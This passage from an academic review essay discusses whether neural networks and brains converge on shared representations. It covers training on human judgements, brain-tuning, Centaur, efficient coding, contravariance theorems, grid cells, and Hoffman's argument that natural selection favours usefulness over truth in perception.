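People often have to learn new distinctions from a few examples. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice at this makes a network's states more human-like. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract thousands of features from CLIP, such as "small animals" or "fabric items", and turned each into a task. A second network had to work out the feature from a sequence of pictures with feedback. The pictures first passed through one of four existing vision networks with fixed weights, and the second network learned a linear map that reweighted and mixed that network's features.

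The remapped states predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original states did for all four networks. They also better predicted how people learned categories and how brain areas that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes responded in fMRI. In a task where people learned which pictures earned rewards, remapping improved the predictions for only two of the four networks.

A control network that learned the same features without inferring which one applied usually did worse. Learning to learn therefore helped more than exposure to the tasks alone. Tasks based on textures and object parts also improved predictions of behaviour less than tasks based on high-level features, but this difference did not appear consistently in the brain data.

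A linear map can't add information about a picture, so the information in the remapped states was already in the original networks. Training changed how much each feature counted. This agrees with Storrs and colleagues' finding that networks have many of the brain's features in the wrong proportions. Demircan and colleagues didn't train on human judgements or brain data, but their tasks came from CLIP, so human captions may have influenced which distinctions the network was trained on.

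### Training on human judgements

A more direct approach is to train networks on people's judgements, but the THINGS odd-one-out answers cover only 1,854 objects. Retraining a large network on so few objects could damage its representations of everything else. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues developed AligNet to avoid this (*Nature*, 2025).

The researchers first made a teacher from an existing network trained on pictures and captions. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear transformation of its internal states, so that similarities between the transformed states predicted human odd-one-out choices, including how divided people were. A penalty kept the transformed states close to the originals. They then used the teacher to choose the odd one out in sets of three ImageNet pictures that no person had judged. Finally, they trained other vision networks, the students,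 to reproduce the teacher's choices, with another penalty for changing the students' weights too much.

The students never learned from people directly, so they could have copied the teacher's mistakes. To check for this, the researchers collected new human judgements on sets of three pictures. In some sets, all three pictures came from one category, such as dogs. In others, two shared a category or all three came from different ones. The students agreed with people better than before on all three kinds of set. They also became better at learning from few examples and at classifying pictures that differed from their training data.

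The improvement shows that a network can take on more of the human similarity structure without losing its other abilities. But a network trained to match human judgements is poor evidence about where that structure comes from. The coarse-label and learning-to-learn experiments are better evidence on that question because their networks weren't trained on those judgements.

E and colleagues trained three Qwen3-VL models on human choices and the reasons behind them. For each triplet, they identified the most influential human dimension with the removal test that Mahner and colleagues used, then had a language model write an explanation based on that dimension. They mixed 80,000 of these examples with 228,000 general ones to prevent forgetting.

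The effects on general ability were mixed. Accuracy rose in all three models on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about pictures, but fell on MMBench, a broader test of understanding pictures.

| Model size (parameters) | MMMU before | MMMU after | MMBench before | MMBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 48.4% | 51.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 50.7% | 54.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
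| 30 billion | 53.2% | 57.6% | 87.4% | 83.9% |

The human dimensions may not have caused the gains on MMMU, since the models were also trained on the general examples and learned to reason before answering. E and colleagues also report that the models' internal states became more similar to fMRI responses. But their maps could show only increases, because the researchers replaced every decrease with a value close to zero, judging the decreases to be tiny and due to noise.

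### Training on brains and experiments

Researchers can also train a network directly on brain recordings, a method called brain-tuning. In a 2024 study, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva further trained speech networks to predict the fMRI responses of people listening to stories. The networks then better predicted new recordings from brain areas that process meaning, and relied less on the sound of the speech to do so. They also improved on several language tasks. Conversely, networks trained to be bad at predicting brain activity get worse at language. These results suggest that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for understanding speech and text.

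Marcel Binz and colleagues used behaviour on a much larger scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took an open language model and trained it further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, each rewritten as text. They compared the resulting model, Centaur, with established psychological models in the equivalent of 16 "cognitive decathlons" of ten experiments each, and Centaur won all 16. The model's internal states also predicted fMRI responses better after this training, although the training included no brain data.

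Critics dispute whether this makes Centaur a model of the mind. E and colleagues object that a system trained only on people's choices may match those choices without capturing how people reached them. Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with a command to choose a particular option, and Centaur often continued to give the answers typical of the original experiment. It may therefore have learned patterns in the data that don't depend on understanding the task.

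These objections concern unusual conditions, and Centaur can still be useful for predicting choices in experiments like those it learned from. Binz and colleagues describe turning the model into a unified theory of human cognition as the next step. Centaur's improved prediction of brain activity is more relevant to comparing internal codes than the fact that it outperformed psychological models, but that evidence has the usual weaknesses of encoding models.

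### Whether a more human-like code helps

Many researchers assume that networks work better if they represent the world as people do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, derived a more complicated prediction from information theory. They imagine a teacher who tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the truck?" The student interprets each answer using its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer carries

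C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

useful bits. With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 answers for each useful bit. With 30% it needs about 8.4, and with 50% the answers are useless. With 90% the figure is back to 1.9, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can simply flip them. Learning from a few examples should therefore be easiest with very high or very low agreement.

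Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested 491 vision networks against more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. The networks that agreed most with people learned best from a few examples, but those that agreed least also did better than those in the middle. Performance on unusual pictures followed the same pattern. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks from each part of the range.

| Agreement with people | Natural photographs that fool most networks | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Black-and-white sketches |
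|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Middle | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

Some of these differences arise because the groups also differ in ordinary accuracy. After the researchers corrected for accuracy, the correlations between a network's distance from average agreement and these three scores were only 0.17 to 0.24. Agreement predicted about 20% of the variance in learning from a single example.

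The low end of the U also fits the theory less well than it appears to. Under the theory, performance is worst at 50% agreement, but the analysis measured each network's distance from the average network, which need not be at 50%. A network that organizes pictures in its own way would be near 50%, not at the low end, where performance should be better. The pattern could also be due to particular network designs. All the networks of one design, BEiT, had very low agreement with people and learned well from few examples, while most MobileNets, which are small networks for phones, had low to medium agreement and learned poorly. An experiment that changed agreement within a single design would be a better test.

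Other results show no consistent benefit. Sucholutsky and Griffiths cite three earlier studies in which networks with low agreement did better at tasks such as classifying pictures. E and colleagues trained networks that improved on one general test and got worse on another. In AligNet, the same networks improved after their similarities became more human-like, but they also learned from a capable teacher model, which could account for some of the gain.

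The benefit also depends on the task. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that the relation between agreement and learning was strongest for everyday objects like those that people had judged, weaker for greyscale pictures of clothing, and weakest for handwritten digits. They argue that human similarity judgements may not help at all with problems such as predicting how a protein folds, and that a network should instead match the physical laws that govern the molecule.

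## Theories of why good solutions would share a code

There are several theories of why networks resemble one another and, in part, the brain. They share the premise that if only a few codes are good for a job, any two systems that do the job well will have similar codes. In some theories, how good a code is depends on how economical it is, and in others on whether it can solve a hard task.

### Removing redundancy

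In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) argued that to understand the early stages of the senses, one has to ask what they are for. He compared neuroscientists to people who study a wing without knowing that birds fly, and who could describe its feathers and muscles in detail without understanding the structure. He proposed that the early sensory stages remove redundancy, the part of a signal that a receiver could predict from the rest.

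Suppose two neighbouring points in a picture are each light half the time and dark otherwise, and they match 90% of the time. Describing them separately takes two bits in total. But once the first point is known, the second adds only 0.47 bits, so the pair contains 1.47 bits of information. A more efficient code has one unit for the first point and another that becomes active only when the second point differs. This code loses no information, and it saves energy because the second unit is active 10% of the time instead of 50%. Two systems that receive the same input and have to encode it efficiently should therefore remove the same regularities.

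Removing redundancy doesn't by itself determine which units a system will have. Principal components analysis also removes correlations, by finding the directions in which the data vary most. A companion paper to the study described next, Olshausen and Field (1996), applied it to 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural scenes. The resulting patterns did not resemble the responses of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to edges of a particular angle and width in one small part of the view.

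Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, added a preference for few active units. Their program describes each patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns and minimizes

Σ (pixel − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ),

where φᵢ is the value of pattern i at that pixel, aᵢ is how active the unit for that pattern is, and S is a penalty that grows with activity. The first term rewards an accurate redrawing of the patch. The second favours a few strongly active units over many weakly active ones, so it rules out most rotations of the code, much like the penalty in the odd-one-out embeddings. After training on natural images, the patterns were small, oriented edges like those that simple cells prefer. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extends the approach to codes with more units than pixels. In such a code, many combinations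 of units can redraw the same patch, and the penalty selects among them.

AlexNet developed edge detectors by learning to label photographs, not by learning to reconstruct image patches with few active units. This suggests that the structure of natural images leads quite different systems to the same early code. Finding edge detectors in both a network and a brain is therefore weak evidence about whether the two have the same goal.

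### Keeping only what matters

Olshausen and Field's program tries to preserve the whole picture. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, describes a system that needs only some of the information in its input. It chooses a code Z for an input X to minimize

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where I is mutual information and Y is whatever the system needs to know. I(X;Z) is the number of bits that the code keeps about the input, which counts as a cost. I(Z;Y) is the number of bits that the code provides about Y, which counts as a benefit. The number β sets how many bits of cost one bit of benefit is worth. A code can't contain more information about Y than it contains about the input, so if β is 1 or less, the score never falls below zero, and a code with a single state for everything is as good as any.

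Suppose the input is a dog, a cat, a car or a truck, all equally likely, and β is 2. The table gives the scores of three codes, where lower is better.

| Code | Bits kept about the input | Score if Y is "animal or vehicle" | Score if Y is the exact item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One state for animals, one for vehicles | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| One state for each item | 2 | 0 | −2 |

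The best code has two states in one case and four in the other, so this theory predicts a shared code only for systems that need the same information. It also doesn't determine the code's geometry, because mutual information doesn't depend on a code's format. Two networks could both have the best possible score even if only one of them represents the dog as closer to the car than to the truck.

### Colour words

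Colour names are a good test because languages divide the same range of colours differently. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats naming as a game in which a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener infers the likely colour from it. A large vocabulary makes the listener more accurate but requires more bits. The paper uses naming data for 330 colour chips from speakers of American English and of 110 languages in non-industrialized societies.

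For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues chose the β at which the language came closest to the theoretical optimum, then measured how far it still fell short. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for a rival theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour words. The actual categories also resembled those of the best artificial language with the same β. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the rival theory. As β increased, the artificial languages gained new colour categories in sudden steps, so β alone could account for much of the variation between languages.

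The result depends on a model of human colour vision. Zaslavsky and colleagues represented each chip as a small cloud of similar colours, in a space where distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The theory explains how people divide up colours, given how they perceive them. A network whose similarities between colours differed from people's would have a different best vocabulary. Zaslavsky and colleagues also used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to refer to each colour, but they tested the theory on languages left out of that estimate.

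*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the same account to names for artifacts and animals. It partly reproduces the order proposed in 1984 for how languages acquire words for kinds of animal.

Artificial networks can develop human-like vocabularies without learning any human words. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had networks send each other signals to identify colours. The networks' naming systems balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but only when the signals were discrete, like words. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that networks developed efficient, human-like systems when they both communicated and learned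 from earlier generations of networks. Either process alone gave a less clear result. These experiments support the idea that human and artificial vocabularies are under a shared pressure to be efficient. That pressure may be much weaker inside a network, because its activation states are continuous.

### Compression in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal states of more than 40 language models with human categories. The human data came from classic experiments in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories, such as how typical a robin is of birds. The researchers sorted each model's states for the items into as many groups as people had used, then measured agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement in the best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a small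 model from 2018, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models up to a hundred times its size.

The models reflected differences within categories less well. In most of them, the correlation between human typicality ratings and an item's similarity to its category name was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best tended to match typicality ratings less closely than the input layer did.

To measure compression, Shani and colleagues adapted the bottleneck objective. They scored a set of categories by

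bits needed to specify an item's category + β × average squared distance of items from their category's centre,

with β set to 1. Categories derived from the models had lower scores than human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively, whereas people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

The comparison favours the models because its distances come from embeddings, and k-means, the method that formed the models' groups, chooses groups to make those distances small. People did not form their categories to suit any model's embeddings, so we would expect their categories to score worse even if people compressed just as much. The score also has no Y, because Shani and colleagues replaced usefulness with closeness within a category. If people need to know whether an animal bites or can be eaten, their categories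 could be close to optimal for that purpose and still score poorly. The poor match with typicality ratings is better evidence of a difference between people and models, because it doesn't depend on the score.

### Hard tasks and few solutions

In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed another reason for convergence, which they called the contravariance principle. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions a network of a given size can find, and the more alike any two solutions will be. One argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is similar, but that hypothesis also covers systems with different tasks in the same world, while the contravariance principle concerns systems that solve the same task.

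In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Aran Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems. They compare two networks after each unit adds up its inputs but before it replaces a negative sum with zero. The networks match weakly at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's sums into the other's without merging any. They match strongly if individual units correspond, apart from order and scale.

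Let d be the number of units in the layer, and let m be the smallest number of units whose nonlinear step a network needs there to reach a given level of performance. A harder task has a larger m. If two networks match weakly at this layer and at the next one, then

share of matching axes ≥ m/d.

Suppose a task requires 600 such units. In a layer of 800 units, at least 75% of the axes must match. In a layer of 4,096 units, the minimum is about 15%. The actual share may be higher, because every unit whose nonlinear step affects the result has to match, and a wide layer may use more units than the task requires.

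The proof relies on the abrupt change in slope when a unit's sum crosses zero. If a layer has two units with sums x and y, replacing negative sums with zero makes the values in the next layer change slope along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, like a sheet of paper with two creases. A reversible linear map can tilt or stretch the sheet, but it can't add or remove a crease.

Now suppose the other network's sums are the same but rotated by 45 degrees. The two networks match weakly at this layer, but the other network's creases run along the diagonals, so no linear map can make the next layers match. If the next layers match, the creases must be in the same places. Each crease lies where one unit's sum is zero, and two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other. The units that produce a shared crease therefore correspond, up to scale.

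This theorem assumes that the networks already match linearly at two adjacent layers. Another theorem in the paper shows that if two networks match linearly at their last layer, the layer before it must match strongly, then the one before that, and so on back towards the input. This is because a disagreement in an early layer would pass through the later nonlinear steps and show up in the output.

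The theorem about earlier layers requires minimal solutions, meaning networks without redundant units. Without this condition, networks with identical outputs could differ internally because they could contain units that cancel one another, or a block of layers that performs a long computation and then undoes it. Even minimal networks can be exceptions, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible weight settings. Training doesn't pick weights at random, though, so it could still favour the exceptions.

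Real networks match only approximately, and the guarantee then weakens further back from the output because errors can grow at each layer. If the error doubled at each layer, it would be about a thousand times larger ten layers back, and the guarantee depends on the square of the error. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated how fast errors grow in real networks, so nobody knows how many layers back the guarantee remains useful.

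They have not measured m either. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in trained networks because larger models keep predicting better, which suggests that these models use their extra units. One could estimate m by removing units until performance drops. In transformers, the guarantee about axes covers the units inside each layer's processing steps but not the running total passed from layer to layer, so comparing units in that total could miss a real match.

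Some evidence supports the principle. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues examined networks that feed their output back into themselves. Networks with different starting weights processed information more similarly when the tasks were harder, even though their final weights differed more. But the kind of task matters as well as the number. Demircan and colleagues found that networks were less human-like when their practice tasks came from CLIP's raw activations, which mix concepts, than when each task concerned a single concept. A hard set of tasks might therefore make networks more like each other without making them more like people.

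Yamins and Nayebi also argue that for hard tasks the choice of similarity measure hardly matters, since even good performance on the task leads to matching axes. In practice the measures often disagree. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that duplicated units and biased samples of neurons distort some of the scores, but the disagreement could equally mean that the networks in use don't meet the theorems' conditions.

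### Grid cells

Grid cells became a well-known test of whether training a network on a task produces the brain's code. They are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and the cells in a module share the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain how this helps with path integration, or tracking one's position from one's own movements. Within a module, the active cell and the animal's next step together determine which cell should become active next, wherever the animal is.

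In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to navigate and reported grid-like units in one of its layers. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found grid-like units in a simpler network at about the same time, though the units often fired in square lattices. In both cases, the task alone seemed to have led the network to the brain's solution.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this interpretation in 2022. According to *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), they argued that earlier networks developed grid cells only because researchers had designed a biologically implausible output for them or added an extra goal. Many of the networks had to predict the activity of artificial place cells, each of which responds to a single location. Researchers had made each cell excited at its location and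 inhibited in the area around it, which matches real place cells less well than a simple bump of activity does.

The profile matters because most of its variation occurs at one spatial scale. A code that reproduces it has to repeat at that scale, and forbidding negative activity turns the repeating pattern into a hexagonal lattice. With more realistic place cells, this mechanism often produces no grid cells. Ben Sorscher and colleagues defended the approach in 2023 with a mathematical account of how the lattices arise, and Schaeffer and colleagues published two further rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for finely tuned settings a minor problem, since the brain could use those settings, but they consider the unrealistic place cells more serious.

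Grid-like units may also be too easy to find. Sorscher and colleagues raised the concern that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed noise. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They concluded that grids are a generally effective code, but their finding could also mean the criteria for a grid cell were too loose.

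Dorrell and Whittington calculated which code for position is best under different requirements. If neurons are plentiful, place cells are always best. If neurons are scarce, the best code depends on whether it must support path integration and on how later stages read out the position.

| Readout of position | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
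| Nonlinear | Cells that each respond at several irregular places | Several modules of grid cells |

Animals have several modules, so the brain's code matches only one of the four combinations. Efficient coding of position alone would never produce that code. If one cell in a module responds identically to two places, so does every other cell in the module, which is wasteful unless the animal also needs to update its position easily.

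This account also predicts that successive modules should be tilted at small angles to each other, as they are in recordings, so it does somewhat more than fit known facts. But researchers spent years adding requirements until their networks produced the known answer, so the agreement between networks and brains is weaker evidence of convergence than an unplanned match would have been.

The grid cells in some networks also do a different job from those in the brain. In mice, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration, the tracking of position from one's own movement. But two groups found networks that could still track position without their grid cells. These networks tracked position with other units, which respond in parallel bands across the floor, and used the grid cells to produce the output that the researchers had chosen.

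This dispute does not refute the contravariance theorems, because the networks did not meet the theorems' assumptions. Path integration alone was not hard enough to exclude other codes, and networks with many spare units did not have to find a minimal solution. The networks that predicted artificial place cells were also solving a different task from the animal's.

### The same output from different internals

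In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose outputs match on every input. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so its outputs together form one image. Researchers can also display the activity of each unit as an image.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Over many generations, they bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave a network of the same design random starting weights and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical.

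Inside the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had irregular patterns in all 12 underlying layers and became symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but changing one in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's code fractured, because it splits one regularity into separate pieces, and entangled, because the pieces interfere with each other.

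A rotation of the units doesn't seem to explain the difference. The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues viewed the trained network along its principal components and when they changed its weights in random directions. Ordinary training also produced disorder in networks that used the common rule of replacing negative values with zero.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later versions inherited the symmetry. Ordinary training optimized directly for the final picture, and nothing in that process favored learning symmetry first. People also chose the ancestors, and people tend to like symmetry, so the evolved network's human-like organization may partly reflect human taste.

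The example breaks the assumption of minimality. The trained network used many more patterns than necessary, while the evolved one had only 24 distinct patterns. Even the evolved network contained redundant units, because Kumar and colleagues had to add units that copy a value from one layer to the next so that it would have the same layered design as the trained one. The task was also easy, since a network can draw one picture in many ways. The theorems don't cover the sine waves and bell curves that the evolved network uses as its nonlinear steps. Identical behaviour on every input is therefore not enough for a shared code, even between networks of the same size and design.

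It is much less clear whether large models have fractured codes. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It might have learned one general procedure or just more special cases, and we can't tell which from its answers. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether a network that had to draw thousands of skulls would learn symmetry.

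In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training can produce more regular codes if it includes a suitable penalty. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalized the first network when its activations were hard to compress. With the penalty, the internal patterns of a network that drew a butterfly followed the butterfly's structure much better, although its output barely changed.

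They also tried the penalty on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. Here, x divided by y is the whole number z from 0 to 96 for which z times y leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. Without the penalty, a typical network solved the training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. The best version of the penalty cut the median number of steps about twelvefold. In the network without the penalty, regular patterns formed gradually during the long delay between solving the training problems and solving new ones. This fits the contravariance principle, because many codes can store the answers to a fixed list of problems, but far fewer work for every problem of that kind.

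## Theories of whether selection favours truth or usefulness

Two systems can share a code and both be wrong, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Theories of convergence therefore leave open whether a process that rewards performance, such as natural selection or training, also rewards accuracy. Most vision scientists have assumed that it does, since an animal that sees the world accurately should survive better than one that doesn't. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that selection rewards perception only for being useful, and that useful perception is generally inaccurate. Their arguments concern animals, but similar reasoning applies to language models, because training rewards them for predicting text rather than for representing the world accurately.

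### Perception as a computer desktop

According to Hoffman's interface theory of perception, the objects and colours that people see are like the icons on a computer's desktop. An icon's colour, shape and position don't resemble anything inside the computer, but icons let people use the machine without knowing anything about its circuits. A display of the actual voltages would be much harder to work with. Perceptions likewise guide action and need not resemble whatever is really there. One of the theory's examples is the male jewel beetle, which tries to mate with beer bottles. Its way of recognizing females works well enough wherever bottles are rare.

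Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) formalise the idea in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*. They define a perceptual strategy as a rule that assigns a percept to each state of the world. Naive realist strategies give every state its own percept and preserve all the relations between states. Critical realist strategies may leave things out, but the relations between percepts must still reflect relations in the world. Interface strategies have no such restriction. Each class contains the one before it, so the theory's claim is that selection often favours interface strategies that are not realist in either sense.

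To test this, Mark and colleagues let strategies compete in simple games. In one game, two animals each pick one of three territories, which hold random amounts of food. An animal with the "truth" strategy sees the exact amounts. An animal with the "simple" strategy sees only green for amounts above a threshold and red for the rest. Seeing exact amounts takes longer, so the simple animal picks first when the two kinds meet. When two animals of the same kind meet, the order is random. If the amounts run from 1 to 100, the best threshold is about 58, and at that threshold Mark and colleagues' formulas give these average payoffs.

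| Strategy | Payoff against simple | Payoff against truth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Truth | 55.1 | 63.0 |

Simple scores more against either opponent, so in a large population it would drive truth to extinction, even before counting the extra energy that truth uses. But truth loses only because it picks second. If a coin toss decided the order, truth would average 65.3 against simple, and simple would average at most 60.1 against truth. Truth would then score more against either opponent and take over. The game therefore shows that the drawbacks of accuracy can outweigh its benefits, which few people would dispute. Simple is also partly truthful, since green always means more food than red, and Mark and colleagues class it as critical realist.

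Interface strategies have a further advantage when more is not always better. Suppose the amount of salt in a food can be very low, low, high or very high, with payoffs of 1, 9, 9 and 1, and an animal has only two percepts. If the percepts must preserve the order of the amounts, the animal can do no better than to separate "very low" from the rest, and foods that produce the better percept have an average payoff of 6.3. If it can group the amounts freely, it can use one percept for the two middle amounts and the other for the two extremes, which raises the average for the better percept to 9. In the simulations of Mark and colleagues, strategies that had to preserve relations in the world were typically less fit than strategies that didn't.

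### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

A general result followed from Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. Their theorem again compares two strategies for choosing among territories, but this time both animals have the same senses. Both also know how likely each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each percept, and what each state is worth to them. The strategies differ only in how they use this knowledge:

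- The truth strategy works out which state most probably caused each percept, then picks the percept whose most probable state is worth most.
- The fitness-only strategy averages the worth of all the states that could have caused a percept, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the percept with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two percepts, which could be smells. The table shows how probable each food is once the animal has perceived a given smell.

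| Food | Worth | Probability given smell A | Probability given smell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 69.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 23.1% | 60% |

The truth strategy judges that smell A comes from food 2 and smell B from food 3, so it chooses A. The fitness-only strategy chooses B because B is worth 6.6 on average and A only 5. B is worth more because it more often comes from food 1, which is very nourishing.

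The proof starts from the fact that no percept can have a higher average worth than the one that fitness-only picks, since it picks the highest. Truth can therefore tie but never win on the first choice. If the two strategies have different favourites, fitness-only earns more against either opponent, and truth dies out. If they have the same favourite, the result can go either way. What remains is to estimate how often the favourites differ. For n percepts, Prakash and colleagues divide the n ways of agreeing by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing territories, which gives a 2/(n − 1) chance of agreement. Over all possible worths and prior probabilities, fitness-only therefore wins with a probability of at least

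(n − 3)/(n − 1).

This is 33% for 4 percepts, 78% for 10 and 98% for 100. The theorem also holds when worths change over time, because the same worths apply to both animals at any moment.

The last step treats the two strategies' favourites as unrelated. But the most probable state also has the most weight in the average, so in many worlds the strategies will tend to agree. If each percept has only one possible cause, they always agree, however many percepts there are. The bound is plausible only if each percept has many possible causes and their worth varies so irregularly that the worth of the most probable one is a poor guide to the worth of the others.

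A more basic limit is that the theorem compares ways of making decisions, not ways of perceiving. Both animals have the same percepts, and fitness-only also relies on correct probabilities for the states of the world. The animal that loses settles on one best guess and ignores how uncertain it is. Standard decision theory also advises against this. For example, a person should carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is 40%, even though a dry day is more likely. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (Feldman, 2020) points out that nature determines how much an action contributes to fitness, but an animal can only estimate it, using an internal model. This distinction bears on another of the theorem's assumptions, since an animal that had to learn what the foods were worth might need to keep track of which food it had eaten.

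The defenders answer the charge that fitness-only depends on knowledge of the world. According to the abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, if perception involves inference to states of the objective world, a strategy that ignores the true state does better. Prakash and colleagues say that they gave both animals this kind of inference only so that the two could compete on equal terms. They think perceptual inference takes place among the animal's representations, which need not resemble the world at all. On this reading, the theorem counts against the usual theory of perception but doesn't itself establish the interface theory.

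### Which distinctions a code keeps

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to separate how much information a code contains from which distinctions it makes, two questions that the debate tends to treat as one. In the model, the world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and an animal has to report the left digit. The table compares three codes, each with the best possible rule for answering.

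| States that share a percept | Information about the world | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 00 with 01, and 10 with 11 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 00 with 10 | 1.5 bits | 75% |
| None | 2 bits | 100% |

Half of the time, the code in the second row identifies the exact state, which gives two bits. The other half, it leaves two possibilities, which gives one bit, so the average is 1.5 bits. But it gives 00 and 10 the same percept, and these states need different answers, so whatever the animal answers, it will be wrong in one of the four states.

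The one-bit code beats the 1.5-bit code because it keeps the right distinction, not because it contains less information. Adding distinctions to a code can never lower the best possible payoff if they require no extra resources. For example, if an animal that uses the one-bit code begins to tell 10 from 11, it can give both percepts the answer it used to give the merged one and behave exactly as before. The same argument works for any task and any code that splits existing percepts without merging others. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues listed every such pair of codes for three tasks: reporting the left digit, reporting the right digit, and reporting whether the digits differ. In the 135 comparisons, the finer code did better 90 times and equally well 45 times.

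This changes if each bit of information carries a penalty. Even a small penalty makes the one-bit code better than the two-bit code, since both give perfect answers. If the penalty is large enough, an animal does better by giving up some accuracy. A code that only distinguishes 11 from the other three states contains 0.81 bits and allows 75% correct answers, against 50% for an animal that sees nothing. It is better than seeing nothing only if the penalty per bit is less than about 31 percentage points of accuracy.

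A useful code might therefore leave out part of the truth for two separate reasons. Encoding the missing distinctions may harm the animal's fitness more than it helps, or the animal may have the capacity to encode only some of them. Neither would lead selection to favour a code that is inaccurate about the things an animal's actions depend on.

### Many goals for one perceptual system

Each game so far has had a single goal. In the four-state world, one bit is enough for any one of the three tasks. An animal that could switch codes between tasks would need only one bit at a time, but an animal that has to use the same code for any two of them must distinguish all four states, which means representing the whole truth about this small world.

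Marlene Berke and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and supported it with simulations, in which selection favoured accurate perception when goals changed but the perceptual system could not adjust to them. Human perception seems inflexible in this way. People who have measured the Müller-Lyer lines still see them as different lengths, even when they need to know the true lengths. The argument is weaker for perception that depends on the goal. For example, if an animal had a separate circuit for recognizing mates, that circuit could respond to bottles without much harm to the animal.

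The philosopher Manolo Martínez pointed out in 2019 that some information is useful only in combination. Suppose food is present only when the two digits of the four-state world differ, and an animal has two sense organs that each detect one digit. Knowing one digit leaves the chance of food at 50%, so an organ that signalled only the chance of food given its digit would always give the same signal and be useless. To find the food, the animal needs each organ to signal the digit itself, which is a fact about the world and not about the animal's interests. The games of Mark and colleagues don't test this, because in them a single percept indicates what a territory is worth.

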